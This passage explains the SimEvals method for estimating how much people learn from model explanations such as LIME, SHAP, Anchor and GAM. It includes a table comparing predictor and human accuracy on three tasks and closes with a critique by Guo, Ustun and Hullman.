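A trained algorithm can give a rough idea of how much people could learn from an explanation before anyone runs a study. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) call such tests SimEvals in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They label what each participant would see, including the explanation, with the right answer to the participant's question. They train a predictor on some of these examples and test it on others, then repeat this for each type of explanation.

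They tried three tasks. The first was to predict a model's output, with human results from Hase and Bansal for comparison. The second was to say whether the output would rise if a certain feature increased. The third was to detect whether a model's training data contained an error that replaced some high earners' ages with the average age. They recruited 20 people per condition for the last two tasks. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, so those effects serve as its explanation.

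| Task | Information shown | Trained predictor | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| Predict the output | Anchor | 94% | 76% |
| Predict the output | No explanation | 89% | 71% |
| Effect of a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69% |
| Effect of a feature | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| Effect of a feature | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| Effect of a feature | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| Find the data error | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
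| Find the data error | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| Find the data error | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| Find the data error | No explanation | 67% | 41% |

The predictor identified the explanations that helped people most on each task. LIME was best for judging the effect of a feature but much less useful than SHAP for finding the data error, so a general ranking of the methods would be misleading. Small differences in the predictor's accuracy did not show up in people's scores. SHAP raised the predictor's accuracy at judging a feature's effect by about 5 points, but people who saw SHAP explanations scored 7 points lower than those who saw no explanation. That 7-point difference could be due to chance.

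The predictor's level of accuracy is a poor forecast of people's. Using LIME, the predictor judged a feature's effect with 94.5% accuracy after 16 training examples. People averaged 69% after practising on 15 questions with feedback. Chen, Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman object that judging an explanation only by the information it reveals can understate its usefulness. Suppose a doctor learns that a diagnostic model is often wrong. This warning is the same for every patient, so by itself it can't help tell sick patients from healthy ones. But it may lead the doctor to examine patients more carefully and notice a symptom that wasn't among the model's inputs.
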